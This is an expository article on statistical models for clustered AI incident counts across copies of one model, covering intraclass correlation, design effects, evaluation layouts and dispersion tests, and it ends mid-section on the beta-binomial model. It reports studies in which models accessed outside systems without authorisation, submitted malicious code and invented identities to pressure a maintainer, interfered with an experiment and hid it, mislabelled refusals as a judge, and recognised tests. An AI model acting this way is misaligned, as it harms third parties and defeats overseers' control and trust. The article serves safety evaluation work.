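# Statistical models for clustered and overdispersed AI incident counts

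## Why the same average rate can hide very different chances of many incidents at once

Companies that deploy an AI model usually run many copies of it at once, all with the same weights (the numbers set by training). Copies sometimes misbehave. For example, one might delete files it had no permission to touch, or mislead the person who gave it a task. Statistical models for incident counts estimate how many copies will misbehave in the same period and, in particular, how likely it is that many will. Statisticians developed these methods, which predate AI, for factory accidents and for disease within households. Engineers and lenders also use them for parts that break together and borrowers who default together.

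An incident is one copy misbehaving once, under a definition the analyst fixes before counting. The incident count, K, is the number of copies out of n that misbehave in the same time window. A context is any circumstances that several copies share, such as a prompt, a task, a set of tools, an environment or an hour of the day. The mean rate, μ, is the probability that a copy misbehaves, averaged over contexts.

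The simplest model of K is the independence model, in which every copy misbehaves with probability μ regardless of what the others do. K then follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) μ^k (1 − μ)^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. Together, n and μ determine the whole distribution of K, including the tail probability P(K ≥ k), the chance that at least k copies misbehave in the same window. An evaluator who measures a rate of 1% and puts it into this formula gets a probability for large simultaneous incidents without having collected any data on how often copies misbehave together.

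### Ten copies and one bad day in ten

Suppose ten copies have a mean rate of 1%, and an operator counts incidents each day. Under the independence model, every copy has a 1% chance of misbehaving every day. Suppose instead that one day in ten is bad. On a bad day every copy has a 10% chance of misbehaving, and on other days no copy misbehaves. The mean rate is still 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, so an operator who pools the runs from many days records about 1% in both cases.

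| On a given day | Independence model | One bad day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of incidents | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| At least two | 0.0043 | 0.026 |
| At least three | 0.00011 | 0.0070 |
| At least four | 0.0000020 | 0.0013 |
| At least five | 0.000000024 | 0.00016 |

The right-hand column gives binomial probabilities for ten copies at a 10% rate, multiplied by the one-in-ten chance of a bad day. Three or more incidents happen about once in 140 days in the clustered case and about once in 24 years under independence. The ratio between the two columns grows with the number of incidents, from roughly 60 for three or more to 640 for four or more and nearly 7,000 for five or more.

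Clustering lowers the chance of at least one incident, because it packs the same average number of incidents into fewer days. This holds for any pattern of clustering. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove it in *When More Sampling Hurts* for repeated attempts at a question, where the event is a correct answer, and the same algebra applies to misbehaviour. If p is the probability of misbehaviour in a given context and μ is its average over contexts, the chance of no incident is the average of (1 − p)^n over contexts. That function curves upwards in p, so its average is at least (1 − μ)^n. The clustered system therefore has more days without incidents than the independent one (93.5% against 90.4%), and an operator who judges safety by those days will prefer it despite its higher chance of many incidents at once.

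### Why copies share causes of failure

Copies of a model with identical weights misbehave in clusters only if their rate of misbehavior changes with context and they share a context. Identical weights matter because a context that raises the rate for one copy raises it for all of them. If the model instead misbehaved with a probability of exactly 1% in every context, a thousand copies would misbehave independently despite their identical weights, since each copy's output depends partly on its own random draws.

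There is good evidence that the rate changes with context. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed ten frontier models in 35 simulated workplace scenarios, running each model 25 times in each scenario. While doing routine tasks, the model came across a threat to itself, its goals or its resources, and an opportunity for misconduct. GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 4.2% of runs overall, but in 28% of runs (7 of 25) in one office-administration scenario and in none of the runs in the five legal scenarios. If its rate were 4.2% in every scenario, a given scenario would have seven or more bad runs out of 25 only about six times in 100,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate ranged from 4% to 96% within the legal scenarios. With both the threat and the opportunity removed, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs.

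These scenarios were designed to provoke the models, so the results show how far the rate can move but not how often real deployments resemble the bad cases. Zhang and colleagues also found that no two models had the same pattern of vulnerability. A scenario that triggers one model may not affect another, which is a reason to expect ten copies of one model to fail together more often than ten different models.

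Most direct measurements of how alike the copies are come from tests of correctness. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. On about 80% of problems, all five runs passed or all five failed. The median correlation was 0.744, on a scale where 0 means that runs on the same problem are independent and 1 means that they always agree, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Applying these values to misbehaviour would be a mistake, because the problems were mostly either easy or hard for a given model, and the researchers used a sampling setting with little randomness, which pushes the correlation up.

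Some system designers already treat shared components as a hazard. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which several AI validators vote. As a precaution, its threat model assumes that validators sharing a model family, a prompt template or a body of reference documents may have highly correlated failures, unless calibration data justify assuming a lower correlation.

Research on "algorithmic monoculture" studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately while its correlated failures reduce overall welfare. The name comes from farming, where planting a single crop species raises the risk of total crop failure. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against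 relying on that analogy to make the case. Similar caution applies here, since shared weights are a reason to measure clustering but don't show how much there is.

### From contexts to the variance of a count

The ten-copy example is a special case of a general model in which the probability of misbehaviour, p, varies from one context to the next. The distribution of p across contexts is called the mixing distribution, and its mean is μ. In the example, p is 0.10 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9.

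The second ingredient is conditional independence, which means that within a given context, where p is fixed, whether one copy misbehaves does not depend on whether the others do. Copies are then independent on any one day but still correlated when all days are pooled. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the analyst counts as part of the context. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the same difficulty for agreement between different AI models. It measures excess agreement against a baseline of conditional independence, and the amount of excess changes with what the baseline includes, such as the difficulty of each question.

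The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the behaviour of two copies in the same context goes together. Write Y₁ = 1 if the first copy misbehaves and 0 if it does not, and define Y₂ likewise for the second copy. Given p, both misbehave with probability p², so over all contexts the probability is E[p²], the average of p². The covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ is therefore E[p²] − μ², which is the variance of p. Each Y has variance μ(1 − μ), and dividing gives

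ρ = Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)]

In the example, E[p²] = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so Var(p) = 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009 and ρ = 0.0009/0.0099 = 1/11, or about 0.09. Even with this small correlation, an observer who sees one copy misbehave should raise the probability for any other copy from 1% to 10%, because the day must be a bad one. The copies do not influence one another here. Contagion, in which one copy's misbehaviour makes another's more likely, is a different mechanism that can produce the same correlation.

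The variance of K follows from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of any quantity into the average variance within contexts and the variance of the averages between contexts. Within a context, K is binomial with mean np and variance np(1 − p). So

Var(K) = E[np(1 − p)] + Var(np)

The within-context term equals n(μ − E[p²]), and since E[p²] = μ² + Var(p), this is nμ(1 − μ) − n Var(p). The between-context term is n² Var(p). Adding them gives nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1) Var(p), and substituting ρμ(1 − μ) for Var(p) gives

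Var(K) = nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part outside the brackets is the variance under the independence model. The part inside is the design effect, a term from survey sampling, where people from the same household tend to be alike and so provide less information than the same number of strangers. When the design effect exceeds 1, the counts are overdispersed, meaning they have more variance than the independence model predicts. For the ten copies, the design effect is 1 + 9/11, or about 1.8, which raises the variance from 0.099 to 0.18.

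Because the design effect multiplies ρ by n − 1, the same correlation matters more in a larger deployment. With 100 copies and ρ still at 1/11, the design effect is 10. Under independence, the share of copies that misbehave, K/n, approaches 1% as n grows. Adding copies does not remove the difference between days in the clustered case, where the share approaches 10% on bad days and is 0% on all others.

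Bay and Yearick point out that the formula holds even when some pairs of copies are more correlated than others, provided that all copies have the same mean rate; ρ is then the average correlation over pairs. The variance is therefore robust to differences in correlation between pairs, but it does not determine the tail of the distribution. Occasional bad days and a common shock (a rare event that makes all or most copies misbehave together) can have the same μ and ρ but give different chances of a large count.

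### When the mean is enough

Whether correlation matters depends on how harm accumulates. Suppose each incident takes an hour of staff time to fix. The expected total is then nμ hours a day whatever the correlation, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even for dependent events. Ten copies require about 36 hours a year in both columns of the table. For additive harm like this, the mean rate is enough to set a yearly budget, but not to decide how many staff should be on call on the worst day.

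Other harm begins only when enough copies act together, as in voting systems. Under classical Byzantine fault tolerance, a method for keeping a network reliable when some of its members fail, a system needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f failures. Ten members can therefore withstand three failures but not four. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* notes that the classical method assumes members fail independently. Under that assumption, a designer using the ten copies in the example as members would expect four or more failures on the same day about once in 1,400 years. With one bad day in ten and the same average rate, this would happen about once in two years. For threshold harm, the analyst needs the tail probability, here the chance of four or more failures on the same day, and the mean rate is a very poor guide to it.

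Some kinds of harm fall between these cases. If damage requires two copies to cooperate, the relevant quantity is the expected number of pairs in which both misbehave. Ten copies form 45 pairs, so the expected number is 0.0045 under independence and 0.045 in the clustered case, and μ and ρ are enough to calculate it. Sometimes a single incident does all the damage, as when a copy publishes a password that every copy holds. Then only the chance of at least one incident matters, and the independence model overestimates it.

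### Origins in accident statistics

Major Greenwood and Udny Yule studied the same problem in Britain after the First World War, asking whether chance alone could explain repeated accidents to the same factory worker or repeated cases of disease in the same household. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) distinguishes a constant chance for everyone from chances that differ between people from the start and from chances that change once an event has happened. One of its tables covers five weeks of accidents among some 650 women who made high-explosive shells.

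| Accidents per worker | Workers observed | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if risk varied between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 or more | 26 | 8 | 21 |

The same-risk column uses the Poisson distribution, which the binomial approaches when there are very many opportunities for an accident and each carries a tiny risk. It predicts too few workers with no accidents and too few with three or more. The ten-copy example has the same pattern, with days instead of workers. *Munitions Example* (Treibergs, 2011) uses these figures to teach students where the Poisson distribution fits poorly.

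The varying-risk column fits much better, but Greenwood and Yule did not claim that the skewed curve behind it was the true spread of risk. They chose it for convenience and wrote that "no objective evidence favouring one more than another can be produced". They also expected both differences between people and the after-effects of earlier events to play a part in practice.

Accident counts of this kind have no upper limit, but n copies can produce a count of at most n. In 1948, J. G. Skellam modeled counts with an upper limit by starting from the binomial distribution and letting the probability of success vary between sets of trials. This probability followed a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Toxicologists later used this model for litters of laboratory animals, in which the fetuses share a mother much as copies share a context.

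## Collecting incident counts that can reveal clustering, and measuring it

Toxicologists could estimate how alike littermates are because they recorded which fetus came from which litter. Similarly, an evaluator of AI models needs to run one model several times in each context and record which runs shared a context. Many evaluations instead run a model once on each of many prompts and report a single percentage. That percentage can estimate the mean rate μ accurately, but it contains no information about the correlation ρ.

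Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 contexts at random and runs the model once in each. Each run misbehaves with probability μ, averaged over the contexts that might have been drawn. Because no two runs share a context, the total number of incidents follows the binomial distribution, whether p is the same in every context or is 0 in most and 1 in a few. The distribution of results is the same for every value of ρ, so no analysis of these results can estimate ρ. The design effect also equals 1 for every ρ when each context has only one run.

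A second run in each context makes clustering detectable, because the probability that both runs misbehave depends on ρ. That probability is E[p²], which equals μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). At a mean rate of 1%, both runs misbehave in 1 context in 10,000 if ρ is 0 and in about 14 in 10,000 if ρ is 0.13. Putting all 1,000 runs into a single context also fails to reveal clustering, because it measures p precisely there but doesn't show how p varies between contexts.

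### What to count and how to group it

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions from 10 runs, which AISI describes as a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents. In the most serious case, one agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and then created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. Because these actions had one cause, counting them separately could make one persistent copy of a model look like many copies failing together. An analyst can avoid this by scoring each run as 1 if it contains any unsanctioned action and 0 otherwise.

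Incident counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) scored the same responses to risky prompts under three definitions of failure. When only harmful content counted, Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%. Adding answers that did not clearly refuse a harmful request raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%. Adding incoherent text as well left Gemma at 19.5% but raised GPT-OSS to 7.8%. Gemma's rate ranged from 2.5 to 11 times that of GPT-OSS depending on the definition, so an analyst who picks the definition after seeing the counts can choose which result to report.

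Broadwater used another AI model to label the responses, as many evaluators now do, and a judge's mistakes can cluster just as incidents can. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered yes in 86% of calls when told in the prompt that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, and in 17% with the stated consequence reversed. A judge like this would mislabel most runs in some contexts and few in others, and the analyst would mistake the clustered errors for correlation between copies. Analysts can guard against this with little effort by checking a sample of labels by hand from the contexts with the highest counts.

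The evaluator also has to decide which runs belong to the same cluster. The obvious choice is to group them by prompt, but the cause of failure may be narrower or broader than a prompt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arithmetic problems built from templates with changeable names and numbers. In one template, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures came from problems in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. (A failure here meant a wrong majority vote over repeated runs, which filters out one-off errors and makes the pattern sharper.) An evaluator who treated each version of the problem as unrelated would miss what the failing versions had in common.

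Sometimes the cluster is a whole test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four took place in evaluations built by one partner. A misconfiguration connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The cases count as four events when grouped by transcript, but they share one source when grouped by environment. Choosing a denominator is also difficult. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, but most came from work with no comparable opportunity, so dividing four by that number gives a poor estimate of how often copies placed in a faulty environment would gain such access.

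The evaluator should measure correlation at the level that copies will share in deployment. If 100 copies will work from one prompt, the evaluator should group runs by prompt. If the copies will have different tasks but the same tools, the evaluator should measure the correlation between runs that use the same tools on different prompts, which will usually be lower than the correlation within a prompt. If the evaluator records the prompt, scenario, environment and date of every run, an analyst can later calculate ρ at each level.

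### Dividing a budget between contexts and runs

With k contexts and m runs in each, the estimated mean rate has variance

μ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (km)

Dividing the number of runs, km, by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent runs that would estimate μ equally well. The table shows five ways to allocate 1,000 runs when μ is 1% and ρ is 0.13. The last column gives the chance of drawing at least one bad context if 4% of all contexts are bad.

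| Contexts × runs in each | Effective sample size for μ | Expected pairs of incidents in the same context | Chance of including a bad context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | none possible | over 99% |
| 200 × 5 | 658 | 2.8 | over 99% |
| 100 × 10 | 461 | 6.2 | 98% |
| 50 × 20 | 288 | 13 | 87% |
| 10 × 100 | 72 | 69 | 34% |

More runs per context produce more pairs of incidents, which are used to estimate ρ, but the design in the bottom row has too many runs per context. Its 69 expected pairs are an average over many repetitions of the study. About two-thirds of those repetitions would include no bad context and would probably find little or no clustering, while the rest would find a great deal.

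Adding runs in the same contexts also helps only up to a limit. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ, so with ρ at 0.13, 50 contexts can never provide more information than about 385 independent runs. If preparing a new context takes as many resources as C runs, a rule from survey statistics gives the best number of runs per context for estimating the mean as √[C(1 − ρ)/ρ]. At the same ρ, this is about 8 when C is 10 and 20 when C is 60. An evaluator who mainly wants to estimate ρ should lean towards more runs per context than this, but still use enough contexts that the sample is likely to include the bad ones.

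Broadwater's Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing has a suitable layout. It adapts the engineering practice of stressing electronic parts to make rare faults appear sooner. Broadwater took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories, 90 in all, and ran each model 100 times per prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 50 or 20 times per prompt at higher temperatures. Because the prompts are grouped by category, an analyst can estimate correlation both within prompts and within categories. The estimated failure rates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt, and beyond that point money is better spent on new prompts.

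Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial, as a working approximation, and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if responses are correlated. The confidence intervals for the average failure rate do account for differences between prompts, because Broadwater calculates them by resampling whole prompts. The same 90 sets of counts could also be used to estimate ρ, which would measure how large those differences are, but Broadwater does not do this.

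### Scenarios chosen because they produce failures

Many published misbehaviour rates come from scenarios that researchers found by searching for misbehaviour. Lynch and colleagues explored simulated workplaces, kept the scenarios where models behaved badly, and ran each model 20 times in each one. In one scenario, a model objected to an experiment that its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

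The 95% interval for 19 out of 20 runs from roughly 76% to 99%. It describes what another 20 runs of that scenario might give, not how often a real deployment would resemble the scenario. The scenario would add about 0.01 percentage points to the mean rate if one context in 10,000 resembled it, and almost 1 point if one in 100 did. Lynch and colleagues advise caution for this reason, and add that a low rate for another model may only mean that the search did not find the version of the scenario that would have provoked that model.

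An evaluator can oversample tasks that are likely to fail and still estimate the failure rate in deployment, if they know how much each kind of task was oversampled. Suppose a risky kind of task makes up 1% of real use but half of the test, and the model fails on 50% of risky tasks and 0.1% of others. The raw failure rate in the test is about 25%. Weighting each risky run by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each other run by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 gives 0.6%, the correct rate for real use. This technique is called importance sampling, and Kim and colleagues apply it with a program that learns which inputs to concentrate on. In the best case, it needed 1/156 as many runs as uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

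Calculating the weights requires knowing both the test distribution and the distribution in real use. Kim and colleagues knew both because they generated the arithmetic problems themselves. A researcher who invents scenarios, reads transcripts and keeps the interesting ones knows neither, so reweighting can't turn the result into a frequency.

### Fifty contexts with twenty runs each

The following invented data set has the running example's 50 × 20 layout and 1% mean rate, with contexts drawn at random from real use.

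| Incidents in 20 runs | Number of contexts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 |

There are 10 incidents in 1,000 runs. Under the independence model they would touch about nine contexts, but here they touch four. The usual measure of this excess is Pearson's dispersion statistic, which compares the count yᵢ in each context with its expected value:

X² = Σ (yᵢ − mμ̂)² / [mμ̂(1 − μ̂)]

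The estimate μ̂ is 0.01, so each context has an expected count of 0.2 and the denominator is 0.198. Together, the 46 contexts with no incidents contribute about 9 to the sum and the two with one incident contribute about 6. The context with three incidents contributes about 40 and the one with five contributes about 116, for a total of about 172. If the independence model were right, X² would be close to its degrees of freedom, which are one fewer than the number of contexts, or 49.

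The most direct estimate of ρ comes from counting pairs. Each context has 190 pairs of runs, making 9,500 in all. Both runs misbehaved in 3 pairs from the context with three incidents and in 10 pairs from the context with five. The estimate of E[p²] is therefore 13/9,500, or 0.00137, and

ρ̂ = (0.00137 − 0.0001) / 0.0099 ≈ 0.13

Dividing X² by its degrees of freedom gives 3.5, which estimates the design effect 1 + 19ρ and so gives the same ρ of 0.13. Analysis of variance, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, also gives about 0.13. The design effect from the pair-based estimate is 3.4, so the 1,000 runs estimate the mean about as well as 290 independent runs would. The standard error of the mean rate is about 0.6 percentage points, almost twice the 0.3 from the binomial formula.

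An analyst who applies ρ to a deployment has to recalculate the design effect using the number of copies in that deployment. For 100 copies in one context, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.13, or nearly 14. The expected number of incidents is still 1, but the standard deviation of the count rises from 1.0 to 3.7.

Much of this result depends on one context, which had five incidents. Without it, ρ falls to 0.06 and the mean rate to 0.5%. Also removing the context with three incidents leaves no context with more than one, and the estimate of ρ drops slightly below zero. If the five-incident context was sampled fairly from real use, it is the best evidence in the data about the events that matter most, though analysts sometimes remove such contexts as outliers.

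### Testing for clustering when incidents are rare

Analysts usually compare X² with the chi-squared distribution. That approximation is poor when expected counts are as low as 0.2 per context. The statistician Robert Tarone published a test in 1979 that is particularly sensitive to the kind of variation in p that the beta distribution describes, and that allows a different number of runs, mᵢ, in each context:

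Z = [Σ (yᵢ − mᵢμ̂)² / (μ̂(1 − μ̂)) − Σ mᵢ] / √[2 Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)]

If the runs are independent, the first sum has an expected value close to the total number of runs, so Z should be near 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. In the example, Z = (3,434 − 1,000)/195 = 12.5, which is very strong evidence of clustering.

Z also relies on an approximation that needs many incidents. With only ten, shuffling is safer. The analyst repeatedly reassigns the ten incidents at random among the 1,000 runs and counts how many pairs land in the same context each time. The average is 0.86 pairs, and fewer than one shuffle in a million produces the 13 in the data. When every context has the same number of runs, X², Tarone's Z and the pair-based ρ all increase with this number of pairs, so the shuffle gives the same result for all three.

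A confidence interval for ρ needs a different kind of resampling, the bootstrap. The analyst draws 50 contexts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping each context's 20 runs together, then recalculates ρ. This is repeated thousands of times. Drawing individual runs instead would destroy the clustering. In this example, 36% of the resampled data sets lack the worst context and 13% lack the two worst. The middle 95% of the estimates ranges from about 0 to 0.20.

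The shuffle test strongly rejects independence even though the bootstrap interval for ρ reaches zero, because the two methods address different questions. The shuffle shows that these ten incidents did not fall at random. The bootstrap estimates how much ρ would change if the study had drawn 50 other contexts, and with so few bad ones it could change a lot. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the bootstrap cannot produce a context worse than those already in the data. If 1% of real contexts are very dangerous, a sample of 50 will miss all of them 60% of the time.

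### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI ran the cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If the 19 actions fell at random over the 122 runs, a Poisson model would predict at least one action in about 17.6 runs. AISI found them in 10, and random placement would produce 10 or fewer affected runs less than once in ten million tries. The actions were therefore strongly clustered within runs, where a copy that starts on an unsanctioned approach takes several actions to pursue it, but this is not evidence that copies misbehave together.

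The analyst needs affected runs to measure clustering. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the affected runs were runs of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Expected if all models had the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 3.6 |

The dispersion statistic for these three groups is 14.5 on 2 degrees of freedom, but an exact calculation is better with counts this small. If the ten affected runs had fallen at random among the 122, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more only about three times in 10,000, so the models differ in their rates. For someone planning to run many copies of Mythos 5, the test gives an average rate of 21% but no information about ρ among those copies.

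Treating all 43 Mythos 5 runs as one context would leave a single count, which is too few to calculate a dispersion statistic. Nine affected runs out of 43 are consistent with a model that misbehaves 21% of the time everywhere, but also with one that misbehaves often in certain conditions and never in others. AISI used two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks), one established and one new, but its summary gives totals by model only. Counts for each range would help a great deal in telling these possibilities apart. For example, if Mythos 5 had 22 runs on one range and 21 on the other, all nine affected runs would fall on the same range by chance about once in 700 times, whereas a split of five and four would be unremarkable.

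AISI's account of the causes gives some reason to expect clustering. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope, so copies given that prompt shared a reason to misbehave. The faulty prompt does not explain every case, since some affected runs had correct instructions. The runs were also not all independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

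*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports follow-up experiments that deliberately changed the context. The researchers cut the transcript of the most serious run just before the agent submitted its malicious code, then let Mythos 5 continue from a summary of its earlier work, with simulated tools. It continued the attack in every sample, even after the researchers made 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The same model thus had a rate of 21% over the original runs, near 100% from one history, and 12% from that history with an added instruction. Copies that start from a shared summary, as agents on long tasks often do, would all have the rate that summary produces.

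Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. Pooling models with such different rates can badly mislead an analyst about ρ. If each model's rate were the same in every scenario, copies of that model would be independent and ρ would be 0. But an analyst who mixed runs of the eight models in equal numbers and grouped them by model would get a ρ of 0.35, entirely from the differences between models.

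An average attack rate of 60% for Mythos 5 could mean that it always attacks in 60 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 40, or that it has a 60% chance of attacking in each. Its reasoning suggests something closer to the first. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical barrier, such as being unable to create an email account, and a barrier built into a scenario stops every copy that meets it. Counts by scenario would show which pattern is right.

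The scenarios are also an imperfect guide to real use, because some models identified them as possible tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, while Mythos 5 identified a possible alignment test in only 2%. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from how they respond to tests.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and a vote decides the output. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in 1986, using 27 programs written by students at two universities, and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

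In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The task was the same as in the original, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases. They ran those 48 programs on the same million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program.

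Ron and colleagues calculated how many inputs would make two or more programs fail if the programs failed independently, giving each program its own observed failure rate. Multiplying the programs' success rates gives the probability that none fails on an input. A sum of similar products gives the probability that exactly one fails, and the remainder is the probability that two or more do. The calculation predicted 115 such inputs in a million, but the actual number was 429, which is 29 standard deviations higher. Differences in quality cannot explain this excess, because the calculation already allows some programs to be worse than others. Such differences can explain an excess when an analyst pools several models under one average rate.

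The failures were very concentrated. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of those 121 pairs were written in different languages or by different agents. Two of the specification's 15 conditions caused most of the failures. Both involve the smallest circle that encloses three points, and many programs instead computed the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 by outvoting mistakes that only one of the three made. The vote could not remove the circle mistake when two of the three shared it, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

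Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a general account of such results in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. It plays the same part as p does for copies and contexts, so the probability that two independently written versions both fail, averaged over inputs, is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

This exceeds the independence prediction, (E[θ])², unless θ is the same for every input. The excess can arise simply because some inputs are harder for every team, even if the teams don't copy from one another or make the same mistake by coincidence. Suppose a third of versions fail on each of 0.04% of inputs, and no version fails on the rest. On average, one version then fails on about 13 inputs in 100,000. Two versions fail together on about 4 in 100,000, which is 2,500 times the independence prediction, and ρ is 0.33.

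The comparison between finished programs and copies of a model is limited because a finished program always makes the same mistake on the same input, while a copy may not.

### Longer tasks and the choice of baseline

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that models become less consistent as tasks get longer. It splits the errors of several models from 2025 into a systematic part (squared bias), which recurs from run to run, and a random part (variance). The random share of the total, which the paper calls "incoherence", rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests.

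For a yes-or-no outcome this measure has a simple link to ρ. If the correct behaviour is 0 and a copy misbehaves with probability p, its average squared error is p, of which p² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Averaging each over contexts and dividing gives

incoherence = 1 − E[p²]/μ = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

The 50-context data set, with μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.13, has an incoherence of 0.86. When incidents are rare, incoherence is almost exactly 1 − ρ, so the finding implies that ρ should be lower on longer tasks. A likely reason is that each copy builds up its own history as it works, so copies that began in the same context gradually end up in different ones.

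This is a reason not to apply a high ρ from short test questions to long agent tasks, but it does not justify assuming independence there. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only on tasks with a well-defined right answer, and they note that this limits what their method can establish about open-ended goals. The replays of the AISI incident are also evidence against independence. They started far into a long task, and Mythos 5 behaved the same way in every replay because every copy received the same history. Task length may matter less than how much history the copies share.

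Estimates of correlation also depend on what the baseline adjusts for. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* compares 72 models' answers on about 14,000 questions, and 451 models' answers on about 12,000. Against a baseline that adjusts only for each model's overall accuracy, most pairs of models appear strongly correlated. When the baseline also adjusts for each question's difficulty, the correlation shrinks sharply and turns slightly negative for some pairs. A theorem in the paper shows that, for any pattern of agreement, adjusting for some set of hidden factors makes the models look independent.

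This result is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which difficulty is the source of the correlation. The right baseline depends on the purpose. To find out whether copies influence one another, an analyst should adjust for difficulty first and then examine the remaining correlation. An analyst estimating the chance that many copies misbehave at once must not make this adjustment, because copies that share a hard context all face the same difficulty. In the 50-context data set, giving each context its own rate would remove the correlation, but the worst context would still have produced five incidents in 20 runs.

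The choice of models in the comparison has a similar effect. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* restricts the analysis to OpenAI's models, their correlation almost disappears, because questions they all get wrong simply look hard. The correlation returns as models from other companies are added and get some of those questions right. Runs from copies of a single model lack this contrast, so they cannot show on their own whether a context is hard for every model or only for that one. The distinction doesn't change the number of simultaneous incidents, but it matters to an operator who hopes to reduce that number by replacing some of the copies with a different model.

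## The beta-binomial model and how to fit it

The mean rate μ and the correlation ρ alone do not determine the probability of ten or more incidents at once, so an analyst must also choose a mixing distribution for p. A common choice is the beta distribution, which gives Skellam's 1948 model, now called the beta-binomial. It has only two parameters, so an analyst can fit it to a modest number of contexts, and an exact formula gives the probability of every count.

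### From a spread of probabilities to a count

The model generates a count in two steps. It draws a probability p for the context from a beta distribution, and then each of the n copies in that context misbehaves with probability p, independently of the others. The beta distribution has the density

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

Here α and β are positive numbers, and the beta function B(α, β) is the area under p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) between p = 0 and p = 1. Dividing by this area makes the total probability 1.

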